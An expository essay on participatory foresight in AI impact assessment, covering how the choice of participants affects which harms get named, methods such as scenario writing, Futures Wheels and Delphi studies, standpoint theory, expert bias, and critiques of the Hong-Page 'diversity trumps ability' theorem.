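# Participatory foresight in AI impact assessment: how the choice of participants changes the risks identified

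## What is participatory foresight, and where does it enter an AI impact assessment?

In participatory foresight, non-specialists and affected people take part in structured thinking about possible futures. In AI governance, it mainly informs AI impact assessment, a procedure for naming, weighing and documenting an AI system's effects on people and society, ideally before anyone uses the system. Much of the argument for including more people rests on the idea that people foresee different harms depending on their stakeholder position, meaning their relation to a technology, such as using it, building it or earning a living from work it can do.

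A news product from December 2025 illustrates such differences. The Washington Post began offering users of its mobile app personalised AI-generated podcasts, which let listeners choose the topics and AI hosts. The newspaper's journalists objected almost at once, and its top standards editor called the errors "frustrating" (Tani, 2025, *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*). Semafor's follow-up story, *‘Iterate through’*, reports that staff described misattributed and invented quotes, and scripts that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's position.

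The people building the product saw the same errors as unfinished work. Between 68% and 84% of scripts had failed in three rounds of testing (testers were told to fail a script when in doubt), but the product review team still recommended release and promised to keep fixing problems. In TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*, a spokesperson defended this as the ordinary way to develop a digital product. Members of the public on Bluesky asked whether audiences wanted the product at all, as reported in The Daily Beast's *Washington Post Triggers Revolt With Humiliating AI Blunder*.

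This anecdote is weak evidence. Bluesky users are not a representative sample of listeners, a company's public defence does not list its developers' private worries, and some of the Bluesky users shared the newsroom's concern about editorial standards. But someone who talked only to the product team would probably have listed different harms from someone who talked only to reporters.

### The steps of an assessment

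Published guides to impact assessment use different terms but mostly agree on the work involved. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) is an international standard on the subject, and the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is a non-binding guide to assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Combined, the guides give roughly six steps. The right-hand column below gives imagined examples, based on the podcast, of what an outsider could contribute at each step.

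| Step | What the assessors do | What a participant might add |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the system | Set out its purpose, data, model, setting and possible misuse | A listener explains that people play podcasts while driving |
| Name those affected | Identify users and everyone else the system touches | A reporter mentions the people quoted, who never agreed to appear in an AI script |
| List harms | Write down what could go wrong, and for whom | Anyone adds a harm that the team had missed |
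| Rate them | Judge how severe and how probable each harm is | Someone who has been misquoted describes how hard it was to put right |
| Choose remedies | Change the system, add safeguards or drop the project | Listeners say whether they would act on a warning label |
| Document | Record the reasoning, report it and review it later | Participants check that their objections are in the record |

The Post's app advised listeners to "verify information" by checking the podcast against its source material, according to NPR's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025). The driving example matters because listeners need a free hand and a screen to do this.

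For the rating step, the Council of Europe breaks severity into scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long) and reversibility (how fully those people can return to their earlier situation). It treats probability separately. Affected people can help judge reversibility, since they are the ones who have to recover.

In practice, outsiders have less opportunity to take part than the table suggests. In the Council of Europe's default sequence, a team of experts scopes the system, makes a first map of possible harms and identifies which systems pose enough risk to need further work. The team decides only afterwards whether to consult affected people, partly to corroborate harms already on the map. The order is flexible, but if a team follows it, a harm that none of the experts thought of can't raise the risk level enough to trigger consultation. The guide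 partly addresses this by asking assessors to reflect on how their own background and position limit what they can see. That is sensible, but it still relies on the assessors to recognize what they have missed.

People can also be consulted without having any effect. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), a study that maps participatory AI projects, separates the stage at which stakeholders can influence a system (anywhere from framing the problem to overseeing the system in use) from whether their input changed any decision.

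The choice of participants ought to matter most in listing harms, one of the six steps. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) divides a team's work into ideating, converging and deciding. People generate impacts, then group them, then work out what to do about them. The later stages deal only with the impacts generated in the first. If a team rates a harm too low, a later reviewer can dispute the rating, but there is no rating to dispute if nobody named the harm. A long list still doesn't guarantee a good decision, as the Post went ahead with its launch even though it already had its failure rates.

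### Plausible futures and the Collingridge dilemma

Listing harms before they happen is part of anticipatory governance, which means studying a technology's social effects during development so that a society can decide how to handle it before habits and investments determine the outcome. Its practitioners mostly don't claim to predict anything. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, cite a standard division of scenarios into those about what will happen, what can happen, and how to reach a chosen target. An impact assessment mainly needs the second kind. Such a scenario doesn't have to be likely, but it has to be plausible, meaning that each step could follow from the one before, starting from how things are now.

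Foresight is hard to grade because a good warning can prevent the harm it predicts. Suppose a panel warns that an AI podcast will invent quotes, the publisher adds a check in response, and no invented quote ever airs. The warning was good even though it never came true. Counting hits and misses is therefore not enough on its own, and researchers usually compare lists of harms with one another or ask judges to rate them.

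The reason to do participatory foresight early is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows much about its effects. By the time the effects are visible, people and firms have adapted to the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, apply the dilemma to AI and add that people undervalue distant outcomes, overlook failures that cascade from one system to the next, and play down rare events even when these would be very bad.

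Fröhling and colleagues use a nine-point scale of technological readiness, from 1 (someone has observed the basic principles) to 9 (the system is in full operation). Earlier researchers whom they cite thought that simulated futures become informative only once a technology reaches about level 4. Fröhling and colleagues deliberately included a technology at an earlier stage, a level 2 app for arranging assisted dying. They also covered companion chatbots, which are at level 9.

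The dilemma alone isn't a reason to ask ordinary people, though it is sometimes taken as one, because nobody, including consumers, has experience of a product that doesn't exist yet. Participants do know about their own lives, such as when they listen to the news or who pays them for writing it. Participation helps at an early stage to the extent that this knowledge applies to the new technology, and it seems likely to apply better to a podcast than to something with no familiar predecessor.

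### Scenario writing, the Futures Wheel and the Delphi study

In scenario writing, participants each write a short story about a plausible future in which the technology has some effect. In the version proposed by Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) in *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI*, participants first read about what the technology can do, where it fails and how it is developing, and get advice on writing a good story. They write alone, then answer questions about their own story, such as which values are at stake or what could prevent the harm. Researchers then read all the stories and give each relevant passage a code, which here is a label naming one specific harm. For *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), the same three researchers collected stories about personal chatbots from 106 people in the United States. They had earlier used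 the method to compare news consumers, developers and content creators. They concede that slanted instructions will bias the stories, which matters a good deal when comparing groups.

In a Futures Wheel, participants map chains of consequences instead of writing a plot. They write the technology in the middle of a sheet of paper and ask, "If this occurs, then what happens next?" Each answer is a first-order consequence. Asking the same question about each answer produces second-order consequences, and a third round is usually enough. With the podcast in the middle, one chain might run from invented quotes, to sources who refuse interviews, to thinner reporting on the subjects those sources know about. People can do this alone or in groups, without special expertise, and *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) mentions an earlier application with more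 than 250 participants in six countries. In the group procedure that Govers and colleagues describe, a first-order impact goes on the wheel only if everyone agrees that it is plausible, so a worry that makes sense only from one participant's position could be left out.

A Delphi study asks experts the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, they see a summary of each other's answers and can revise their own. The method suits judgements that experts can compare, such as ratings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 international AI experts in three rounds in late 2025. They rated 24 risks on probability, severity, who is vulnerable and who is responsible. The five risks they rated most severe over the next five years included dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and false information. Participants in such a study weigh a list of harms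 they are given, whereas scenario writers come up with their own.

### Where lists of harms usually come from

According to Kieslich and colleagues, most existing lists of AI risks draw on scholarly literature, company reports and expert judgement. A literature review costs little, anyone can check it, and it builds on harms already documented. An expert workshop can examine technical failure modes that most consumers could not describe.

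Both approaches have limits. A reviewer finds what others have published, which favours known harms over new ones. The gap between the two approaches is smaller where reviewers also read newspapers and civil society reports, since affected people appear in those. An expert workshop reflects the views of whoever is invited. It can also lose ideas that its members have, because people wait their turn to speak or worry about how a suggestion will sound. Govers and colleagues give these two problems of free-form brainstorming as reasons for using structured methods. Structure eases both problems for any group, expert or lay, so a lay panel with a good method could outperform an expert panel with a poor one because of the method, not the participants.

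Kieslich and colleagues also point out that whoever runs the assessment has the power to decide which impacts to examine, and that European law leaves much of that decision to technology providers, who may prefer to find risks that are cheap to fix. A later paper, *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026), offers their method as a complement to existing assessments, with a guidebook for scientists, policy makers and legislators. Participation also has drawbacks, since organisers must pay participants and spend time reading what they write, and a standards body can't easily turn the resulting stories into a metric.

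### Diverse in what sense?

Advocates of broad panels often use "diversity" to mean several things at once. Cognitive diversity means differences in what people know, notice and infer. Demographic diversity means differences in age, sex, ethnicity and the like. Stakeholder breadth is the number and variety of stakeholder positions represented in an exercise.

Demographic diversity is the easiest to recruit for, because a survey company has its members' age, sex and country on file and can fill quotas. For stakeholder breadth, organisers first have to decide which positions exist and then screen for them, for instance by occupation, or by going through a trade union or patients' group. The Council of Europe suggests looking for people who are disproportionately at risk, are especially vulnerable to the harm, or have little influence over the design.

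A demographically diverse group can easily lack a broad range of perspectives. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation*, 40 people filled in Futures Wheels about an AI companion. All of them used AI chatbots at least once a week, and half did so several times a day, so the group included no one who avoids chatbots.

Cognitive diversity is the hardest to recruit for, because organisers have no record of what a person will notice. They could test people's knowledge or reasoning style beforehand, but researchers more often infer cognitive diversity afterwards from differences in participants' answers. This can make the argument circular. If different answers are the evidence for cognitive diversity, then "cognitively diverse groups give more varied answers" is true by definition. To avoid this, researchers need a measure of how people think that doesn't depend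 on the harms they list.

So organisers use position or demographics as a proxy. This is reasonable up to a point, because *My Future with My Chatbot* found that anticipated impacts varied with writers' social background and attitudes to AI. But the proxy can mislead. Two reporters of different age and ethnicity who trained in the same newsroom may both fear invented quotes. Two programmers of the same age and sex may foresee quite different risks if one has a sister who lost her copywriting clients to a chatbot. People also hold several positions at once. Nearly every developer of a news product, for example, also reads the news.

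A separate reason to include a wide range of stakeholders is that people arguably deserve a say in what affects them, even if they identify no new harms. This argument about legitimacy may well be right, but it can't be settled by counting harms.

### How often outsiders take part

Barnett and colleagues studied how computing researchers use scenarios. They searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large publisher of computing research, for papers from January 2015 to January 2025 that used scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. After screening 555 records, they kept 59 papers. Use of the method has grown quickly, from an average of about two papers a year between 2015 and 2020 to 15 in 2024. AI was the main subject of 21 of the 59 papers, and all but one of those 21 date from 2022 or later.

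Only 10 papers aimed mainly to anticipate threats and risks. The largest group, 22 papers, aimed to learn what stakeholders need and value. Another 12 aimed to help marginalised groups imagine their own technological futures, another 10 to provoke ethical reflection, and 5 to explore how people perceive novel technologies.

Barnett and colleagues sorted the papers into four levels of participation. At the lowest level, "consult", participants only ranked or commented on existing options, as in 21 papers. In 13 papers ("include"), they could change what the researchers had drafted, and in 17 ("collaborate"), they helped to create it without having equal authority. Participants were central throughout and had authority over the outcome in only 5 papers ("own"). The remaining 3 involved nobody but their authors.

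Non-experts played a crucial role in 64% of the papers. That figure overstates how often they helped list harms, because it includes the 17% of papers in which experts wrote the scenarios and non-experts only evaluated them. Non-experts helped write the scenarios in 47% of the papers, including 20% in which they wrote them alone. In another respect, the 64% may be too low. Barnett and colleagues count anyone with a professional background in the technology or its field of use as an expert, so a journalist assessing a newsroom tool could be classed as an expert alongside the engineer who built it. Their search terms were also all variants of "scenario", "speculative design" and similar phrases, so the search could easily have missed a study that used only a Futures Wheel or a Delphi questionnaire.

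## Why would people in different positions foresee different harms?

An editor and an engineer assessing the same newsroom tool could list different harms for at least four reasons. They may have experienced different harms in the past (exposure). Their jobs may have taught them different things about how systems fail (working knowledge). Their incomes may make some harms uncomfortable to think about (interest). The assessor's questions may also have prompted some answers and not others (framing). Arguments for broad panels often don't distinguish between these reasons, although they have different implications for the panel's organiser. If exposure matters most, the organiser should look for people whom similar systems have already harmed. If framing matters most, rewriting the questionnaire would be cheaper than recruiting more people.

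### Exposure

People tend to know about the harms that affect them. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that people affected by algorithmic systems are often the foremost experts on the harms they regularly face and on how to avoid them.

A risk-scoring tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, helped child welfare screeners decide which reports of possible abuse needed an in-person investigation. The tool drew on public agencies' records, including mental health and criminal justice records, sometimes for several generations of a family. A parent who has relied on public mental health services can see that asking for help creates a record that might later count against them, while a parent who paid a private therapist may never think of this.

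The argument assumes that harms fall unevenly, that the people affected notice them, and that not everyone else hears about them. Their experience helps predict the harms of a new system only if those harms resemble the harms of older ones.

The assumption that people notice the harms they experience is probably the weakest. Metcalf and colleagues mention that levels of lead exposure that regulators once permitted turned out to affect children's thinking and behaviour. Families living with the lead couldn't easily have identified it as the cause. Many AI harms are also hard to notice. A job applicant rejected by a screening model may hear nothing, just like any other unsuccessful applicant. So exposure better explains why people would foresee misquotation than why they would foresee statistical discrimination. Even for visible harms, the explanation would fail if people who had suffered one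 named it no more often than similar people who hadn't.

### Working knowledge

A person can also know about a harm without suffering it, because their job involves causing, preventing or cleaning up after it. A developer knows that a language model can produce a fluent quotation that has no source. An editor knows which checks people skip when a deadline is close. Consulting such people helps only if they learn things at work that they don't write down, and can recall them when asked about a product that doesn't exist yet.

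Metcalf and colleagues describe how assessors of environmental projects combine knowledge from different fields. A chemist knows how a toxin moves through groundwater, a clinician knows what it does to the body, and a developmental psychologist knows how exposed children learn. None of them alone could trace the whole path from a leak to a child who struggles at school. For an AI podcast, a developer might know that the model invents quotes, an editor might know that nobody listens to each episode before release, and a reporter might know that a source who feels misrepresented stops returning calls.

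If working knowledge helps in this way, participants mostly contribute individual steps that could lead to a harm, and the harm becomes visible only when someone puts the steps together. A study in which people write alone and researchers count the harms in each text would miss much of this benefit.

Job titles are a poor measure of working knowledge of AI. A developer who maintains payroll software may know no more about language models than a keen user does. Differences in vocabulary can also make the same harm look like two, as when a developer writes "hallucination" and a listener writes "made-up quote". If translating the jargon removed the differences between groups, working knowledge would not explain much.

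### Interest

People may overlook harms when their income depends on doing so, and dwell on harms that threaten their income. They can do this sincerely, since someone who has spent years on a product often believes in it.

Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, examined two national Delphi studies of technology, one German (1993) and one Austrian (1998), in which experts rated their own knowledge. Experts who rated their knowledge higher made more optimistic assessments. Among those who gave themselves top ratings, people in business were more optimistic than people in academia or public administration, especially about whether a technology would be realised, how innovative it was, and the prospects of leading its commercial use.

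Everyone in that comparison claimed top knowledge, so the gap between business and academia may reflect the effect of money on judgement. But optimists may also be more likely to go into business. Tichy attributes part of the optimism to experts underestimating how hard it is to realise and spread a technology, which people with no financial stake could do too. Optimism about a technology's prospects is also not quite the same as failing to name its harms.

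For content creators, interest would work in the other direction. An illustrator who predicts that image generators will eliminate commissions might be exaggerating a threat to their own income. But the illustrator may also have lost clients already (exposure), and knows which jobs clients will accept in a cheaper, rougher form (working knowledge). All three mechanisms lead to the same prediction, so a reader can't tell from the prediction alone which of them produced it.

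Having a stake in a product may also affect how people rate its harms more than which harms they name. If a stake influenced the Washington Post team's decision to recommend release, it made the errors seem more tolerable but didn't hide them. If people with a stake named harms as freely as outsiders did and only rated them lower, their stake would be a weak explanation for why the two groups' lists differ.

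### Framing

The way an assessor sets up the exercise can also lead groups to give different answers, or misleadingly similar ones. Metcalf and colleagues argue that assessors' tools shape which harms come to light, because participants' answers depend on the questions, which vary with who is asking.

Metcalf and colleagues' main example is Facebook's 2018 assessment of its effect on human rights in Myanmar. Critics had accused the company of playing a key role in a conflict that forced 650,000 Rohingya to flee to Bangladesh. The consulting firm Business for Social Responsibility worked from internationally recognised lists of rights and found effects on security, privacy and freedom of expression, among others. Under security, the consultants noted that Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts that people used to incite violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the consultants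 never mentioned the refugee crisis, and they mentioned genocide only twice, once in connection with action Facebook had already taken and once in connection with help it could offer victims. The list of abstract rights had no obvious place for the people who had fled. The assessment still had some effect, since Facebook removed a number of accounts linked to the military after it and public pressure.

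A broader panel wouldn't have solved this by itself, because the template had no place for refugees to record much of what they knew.

Watkins, Moss and colleagues point out in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that assessors who work before a system's release have to rely on existing information, such as earlier uses and test measurements. The metrics available also affect which harms assessors look for. Metcalf and colleagues note that fairness researchers, at least in the United States, have concentrated on disparities between groups that employment discrimination law protects, so assessors are better equipped to find those disparities than other harms.

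Metcalf and colleagues call the underlying problem the assessor's regress. Judging whether an assessment has found enough of the harms requires knowing what the harms are, which itself requires an assessment. Nobody has the complete list, so nobody can calculate coverage (the share of all relevant harms that at least one participant names) exactly. Metcalf and colleagues think the regress ends only when a legitimate outside body with the power to demand changes builds agreement that the list is adequate. That seems right as a matter of governance, though people can agree on an incomplete list.

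Framing is at least easy to investigate, because researchers control the wording of their questions. If people named the same harms under very different wordings, researchers could rule out framing as an explanation.

### Situated knowledge and standpoint theory

The philosophical idea that position shapes knowledge predates AI assessment. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) criticised the "god trick" of pretending to see everything from nowhere. She argued that all seeing, by animals and machines alike, happens from somewhere, and that people who admit where they stand can answer for what they claim to see. She also rejected relativism, arguing that relativists perform the same trick because treating every position as equal is another way of claiming to stand nowhere.

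Parts of Haraway's essay complicate simple arguments for broad panels. She warned against romanticising the views of less powerful people, which she thought needed critical examination like anyone else's. She also rejected the idea of forming a whole picture just by adding partial views together. An organiser who merges three groups' lists of harms is doing more or less that, whereas Haraway wanted people in different positions to question and interpret one another.

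Standpoint theory makes the stronger claim that people whom a society systematically marginalises may know some things better than privileged people do, because of what they typically experience and how they understand it. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, calls this an inversion thesis. A live-in cleaner, for example, has to learn an employer's habits to keep the job, while the employer can get by without knowing much about the cleaner. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, argued that researchers achieve "strong objectivity" only if they start their inquiries from the lives of marginalised people, and that the traditional scientific ideal produces a weaker kind.

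If consumers and developers list different harms, that supports the claim that a person's position affects what they can easily know, but not the stronger claim that disadvantaged positions bring an advantage in knowledge. To support the stronger claim, a study would have to show that disadvantaged participants' lists were better in some respect, for instance because they included harms that others missed and that later occurred.

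The stronger claim is also hard to apply to consumers, developers and content creators, because these groups can't be ranked from least to most disadvantaged. A famous columnist is a content creator, some developers work on insecure contracts, and nearly everyone is a consumer. The claim fits better with the Council of Europe's suggestion to look for people who have little influence over a system's design.

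Critics object that standpoint theory is essentialist because it treats all women, or all poor people, as sharing one outlook. They also object that it grants automatic privilege, as if being disadvantaged were enough to make someone right. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, denies that standpoint theorists are committed to automatic privilege and argues that members of dominant groups can reach marginalised standpoints, so that men, for instance, can achieve a feminist one. On this view, people work towards a standpoint by reflecting on their social position and don't get it just by occupying that position. Wylie, in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, restates the theory as a claim that experience and interests make a contingent difference to what people know well, and that the difference depends on the problem or domain. This version requires no shared essence, only that some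 experiences be more common in one position than in another.

These replies are convincing, but they make the theory less useful to someone recruiting a panel. If the advantage varies from problem to problem and takes reflection to achieve, an organiser can't secure it by screening for occupation, and a short online survey may not give people much chance to develop it.

### Would lay people correct experts' biases?

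Another argument for broad panels is that expert foresight is prone to bias. *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023), the study that compared news consumers, developers and content creators, gives this as one reason for including diverse participants.

The claim about bias has decent support. Bonaccorsi, Apreda and Fantoni (2020), in *Expert biases in technology foresight*, reviewed research on cognitive biases and identified where they are most likely to distort technology foresight. They discuss anchoring (staying too close to a starting figure), desirability bias (thinking that what one wants to happen is more likely), false consensus (overestimating how many others agree) and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long things take), among others. Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019), in *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*,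 had a rare chance to compare experts' assessment of the future of medical devices with what had happened five years later. They found both misses and false alarms, which they attributed to cognitive and motivational biases.

Adding lay people to a panel of experts corrects a bias only if the lay people don't share it. That is plausible for desirability bias, because a podcast listener's career doesn't depend on the podcast, but doubtful for overconfidence. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego to estimate ranges for facts about the IT industry and about the university, so each group was expert on only one of the subjects. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, it typically does so only about half the time.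 Adding students to a panel of IT professionals would therefore have brought in people who were about as overconfident as the professionals.

Researchers who document these biases also propose other remedies. Tichy recommends mixing experts of different grades, kinds of knowledge and affiliations. *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies* proposes changes to the design of the Delphi procedure.

Nikolova (2014), whom Kieslich and colleagues quote, makes a better argument for including lay people. She argues that they "bring the specialists' knowledge down to earth" and foresee side effects in everyday life. This argument rests on what lay people are exposed to, so it would hold even if experts had no biases.

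Brey (2017), in *Ethics of Emerging Technology*, is more cautious about public participation. Brey thinks that different people's viewpoints and moral intuitions can enrich an ethical assessment, and repeats a warning that scientists and engineers tend to promote positive visions that help them sell their ideas. But participants may lack the expertise to do the foresight themselves, and if they rely on experts' forecasts instead, they will presumably miss whatever the experts overlooked. Brey describes participatory foresight as usually normative, with citizens stating which futures they would prefer and commenting on scenarios that experts have prepared, which is different from asking them to discover harms. Brey also notes that nobody had yet thoroughly tested how reliable foresight methods are, which is a reason for caution about expert methods too.

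### Reasons to expect similar lists

Most people have not experienced most AI harms themselves. They know about deepfakes or job losses from the news, and developers, reporters and consumers see many of the same stories. When a researcher asks them to name a harm, they may all repeat a recent headline. If so, agreement between groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because their answers are not independent.

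The idea that news coverage shapes which harms people foresee is mostly conjecture unless a study records what its participants have read. The effect of coverage could also be hard to tell apart from the effect of framing. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich and colleagues gave every participant the same information about generative AI, including its problems with accuracy, attribution and bias. If all three groups then wrote about inaccurate news, either the news coverage or this briefing could explain it.

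Shared media coverage might also hide real differences between participants. Each participant in that study wrote one story of about 300 words. If a well-publicised harm comes to mind first, it fills the story and leaves no room for what the participant knows from their own work. Asking the same person for a fourth or fifth harm might bring out that knowledge.

News habits also vary. Developers may read technical forums, while illustrators may follow copyright lawsuits, so the two groups could foresee different harms because of what they read rather than what has happened to them. Attitudes toward AI also differ. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) describes poll results in which AI experts and users of the chatbot Claude were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative. But general attitudes are a poor guide to which harms people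 will name, because two people can name the same harm and disagree about how much it matters.

Lay people may also lack the knowledge to foresee technical or distant harms. Few would think of an attacker hiding instructions in a web page for an AI agent to read, and no one can draw on experience of a harm that hasn't happened yet. Organisers can explain the technology first, but an explanation detailed enough to help will probably also suggest particular harms, which participants may then repeat.

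Finally, positions overlap, and Haraway argued that nobody belongs wholly to one. Developers also read the news, so if only exposure mattered, they should be able to name the harms that consumers name, plus some of their own. A separate group of consumers would add little unless developers' interests or professional habits kept them from mentioning what they know as readers. Harms that only consumers name are therefore better evidence that something besides exposure matters than harms that only developers name.

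### What a study could test

A simple comparison of developers with consumers can't separate these explanations, because the two groups differ in what has happened to them, what they know, how they earn money and perhaps what they read. A better study would vary one of these and keep the others as similar as possible. The table gives one possible comparison for each.

| Explanation | Whom or what to compare | Expected result if the explanation is right |
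|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Reporters whom an AI tool has misquoted, and colleagues whom it hasn't | The misquoted reporters name misattribution more often |
| Working knowledge | Developers of language models, and developers of unrelated software | Those who build the models name more technical failures and explain more of the steps behind them |
| Interest | The same developers assessing their own firm's product and a rival's similar one | They name fewer harms for their own product, although they know it better |
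| Framing | People in one position who receive different briefings at random | Their lists follow the briefing |
| Shared coverage | All groups before and after a widely reported incident | Every group moves towards the reported harm, most of all the people who followed the story |

Only the framing comparison allows straightforward random assignment. Researchers can't randomly choose which reporters a tool misquotes, so a study of exposure has to compare reporters who have already been misquoted with colleagues who haven't. The misquoted reporters may cover more contentious subjects or publish more, and either could affect which harms they think of.

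## Does a diverse group find more than an expert one?

Even if developers and consumers notice different harms, an organiser may not want to invite both. A panel has limited places, and each one given to a podcast listener could have gone to someone who knows more about language models.

The best-known argument for choosing variety over expertise is mathematical. Hong and Page (2004) made it in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, using a model in which a group of randomly chosen problem solvers does better than a group of the individually best ones. They summed this up as "diversity trumps ability", and others have applied it widely. For example, Landemore (2013) argued in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness* that more inclusive assemblies are smarter.

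### Problem solvers as search rules

In the model, a problem is a set of possible solutions, each with a value that everyone agrees on. A problem solver is a search rule that starts at some solution, checks a few others, moves when it finds a better one, and stops when none of its checks finds an improvement. Its ability is the average value of the solutions where it stops, over all possible starting points. Solvers differ in how they represent the problem and in which alternatives they check, a form of cognitive diversity that researchers can measure without looking at the answers.

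Hong and Page tested this in a computer simulation. They arranged 2,000 solutions in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three different whole numbers from 1 to 12 in a fixed order, which makes 1,320 possible solvers. A solver with the numbers 1, 4 and 11 checks one step ahead, then four, then eleven, and moves whenever the solution there has a higher value. It stops when all three checks fail. Groups worked as a relay, with each solver starting where the previous one had stopped, until no solver could improve the solution.

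Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best solvers averaged 92.6, and groups of ten random solvers averaged 94.5. The best solvers resembled one another, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. The gap widened when solvers could look as many as 20 steps ahead (93.5 against 96.1) and narrowed when each group had twenty members (93.8 against 94.7).

The solvers hardly differed in ability, though. In one run that Hong and Page call representative, the best solver averaged 87.3 on its own and the worst 84.3, so the members of a random group were individually almost as able as the best solvers.

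### What the theorem proves

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which in its simplest version makes four assumptions about the pool of solvers:

- No solver ever moves to a worse solution, and running the same solver twice achieves no more than running it once.
- Every solver fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point ("difficulty").
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver moves on from it ("diversity").
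- One solver has a higher average score than all the others ("uniqueness").

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example that meets these conditions. As an illustration, three editors try to improve a newsroom's procedure for checking quotes. The procedure has four possible versions, and the table shows what each editor would change each version into.

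| Starting version | Value | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |
| Average score alone | | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Ana is the best editor, but she gets stuck at b. Ben can turn b into c, and Ana can then turn c into d, so together they reach d from every starting point and score 1. Two copies of Ana would still get stuck at b and score 0.75. Romaniega's claim that no group without the best solver can outperform that solver in this example holds only if success means reaching d. By average score, Ben and Cleo together beat Ana with 0.81, even though neither can get beyond c.

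The theorem extends this to random draws from a pool in which the same solver can come up any number of times. Hong and Page prove that, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N₁ < N, such that a group of N₁ randomly drawn solvers outperforms a group of the best N₁ solvers from a separate draw of N.

The proof first shows that a large enough random group will almost certainly find the best solution. For any solution short of the best, some solver in the pool can move on from it. If each draw has at least a probability m of producing that solver, the probability that n draws all miss it is at most (1 − m)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The proof then shows that the other group ends up no better than the best solver alone, and by assumption that solver sometimes fails. As the organiser draws more solvers for this group, more copies of the best solver turn up, until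 they fill all N₁ places.

### Clones and random selection

Thompson, a mathematician, showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is false as stated. If two solutions have equal value, a solver can meet the diversity condition by moving from one to the other without improving the result, so the group can stay stuck. Ruling out ties repairs the proof, but Thompson argues that the repaired theorem is trivial.

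Thompson illustrates this with a die whose faces stand for six solvers, with number 1 as the best. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce every face at least once, so the "random" group contains all six solvers, including the best. Ten thousand throws will produce number 1 far more than fifty times, so the "best" group, made up of the best fifty throws, is fifty copies of solver 1. Unsurprisingly, all six solvers together beat solver 1 alone. The result also doesn't help an employer choose between applicants, because each applicant can only be hired once.

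Romaniega lists eleven assumptions behind the theorem, several of which Hong and Page left implicit, and shows that the theorem depends on filling the expert group with copies of the best solver. A hundred copies achieve exactly as much as one, whereas real experts who got stuck might divide up the work or keep thinking. If the organiser couldn't pick the same solver twice, the expert group would have to include the second-best and third-best solvers, and the theorem would no longer guarantee that the random group does better.

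Hong and Page's theorem compares the best individual with a group large enough to include whoever is needed to beat that individual. It doesn't settle the question they use to introduce their work, which is whether an employer should hire the twenty highest-scoring applicants or twenty random ones.

Romaniega also proves a rival theorem in which ability trumps diversity. Here, one member of the diverse group makes one solution slightly worse, and a disagreement between members ends the search. The diverse group then sometimes stops too early, while the able group always reaches the best solution. Romaniega doesn't claim that this theorem describes real groups either. It shows that small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result.

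### What survives

Page replied to Thompson in 2015 that the counterexample broke a condition in his book, that some solvers can always find a higher-value solution. Daniel Kuehn argued in 2017 that a tie-breaking rule would be enough. Romaniega answers that Page worded the condition differently in the book, and that a tie-breaking rule only chooses between two equally good solutions, when the problem is that no solver can improve on either. The critics have the stronger case, because Page's stronger condition repairs the theorem by putting more of the conclusion into the assumptions.

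The simulation is harder to dismiss. Thompson reproduced its result but attributed it to randomness rather than diversity, because groups with the highest possible diversity score did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Grim, Singer and colleagues reran the simulation with groups of nine on 1,000 landscapes in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), and the random group beat the expert group 97.6% of the time.

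They then designed groups to cover as many different step lengths as possible, and these beat the random groups by a significant margin. Hong and Page's diversity score doesn't measure this coverage because it compares step lengths position by position. It rates solvers with the step lengths (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although both use the same three. So the random groups seem to have won because they covered more step lengths, not because they were random.

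Grim and colleagues also found limits to the result. On a random landscape, the solver that does best on one problem does no better than the others on the next, so its success is mostly luck. When they smoothed the landscape so that neighbouring solutions had similar values, ability carried over from one problem to another. Past a certain smoothness, groups of the best performers narrowly overtook random groups (0.760 against 0.756 in one setting). Random groups regained the lead when solvers had a wider range of step lengths, and the best performers had the advantage when groups were smaller.

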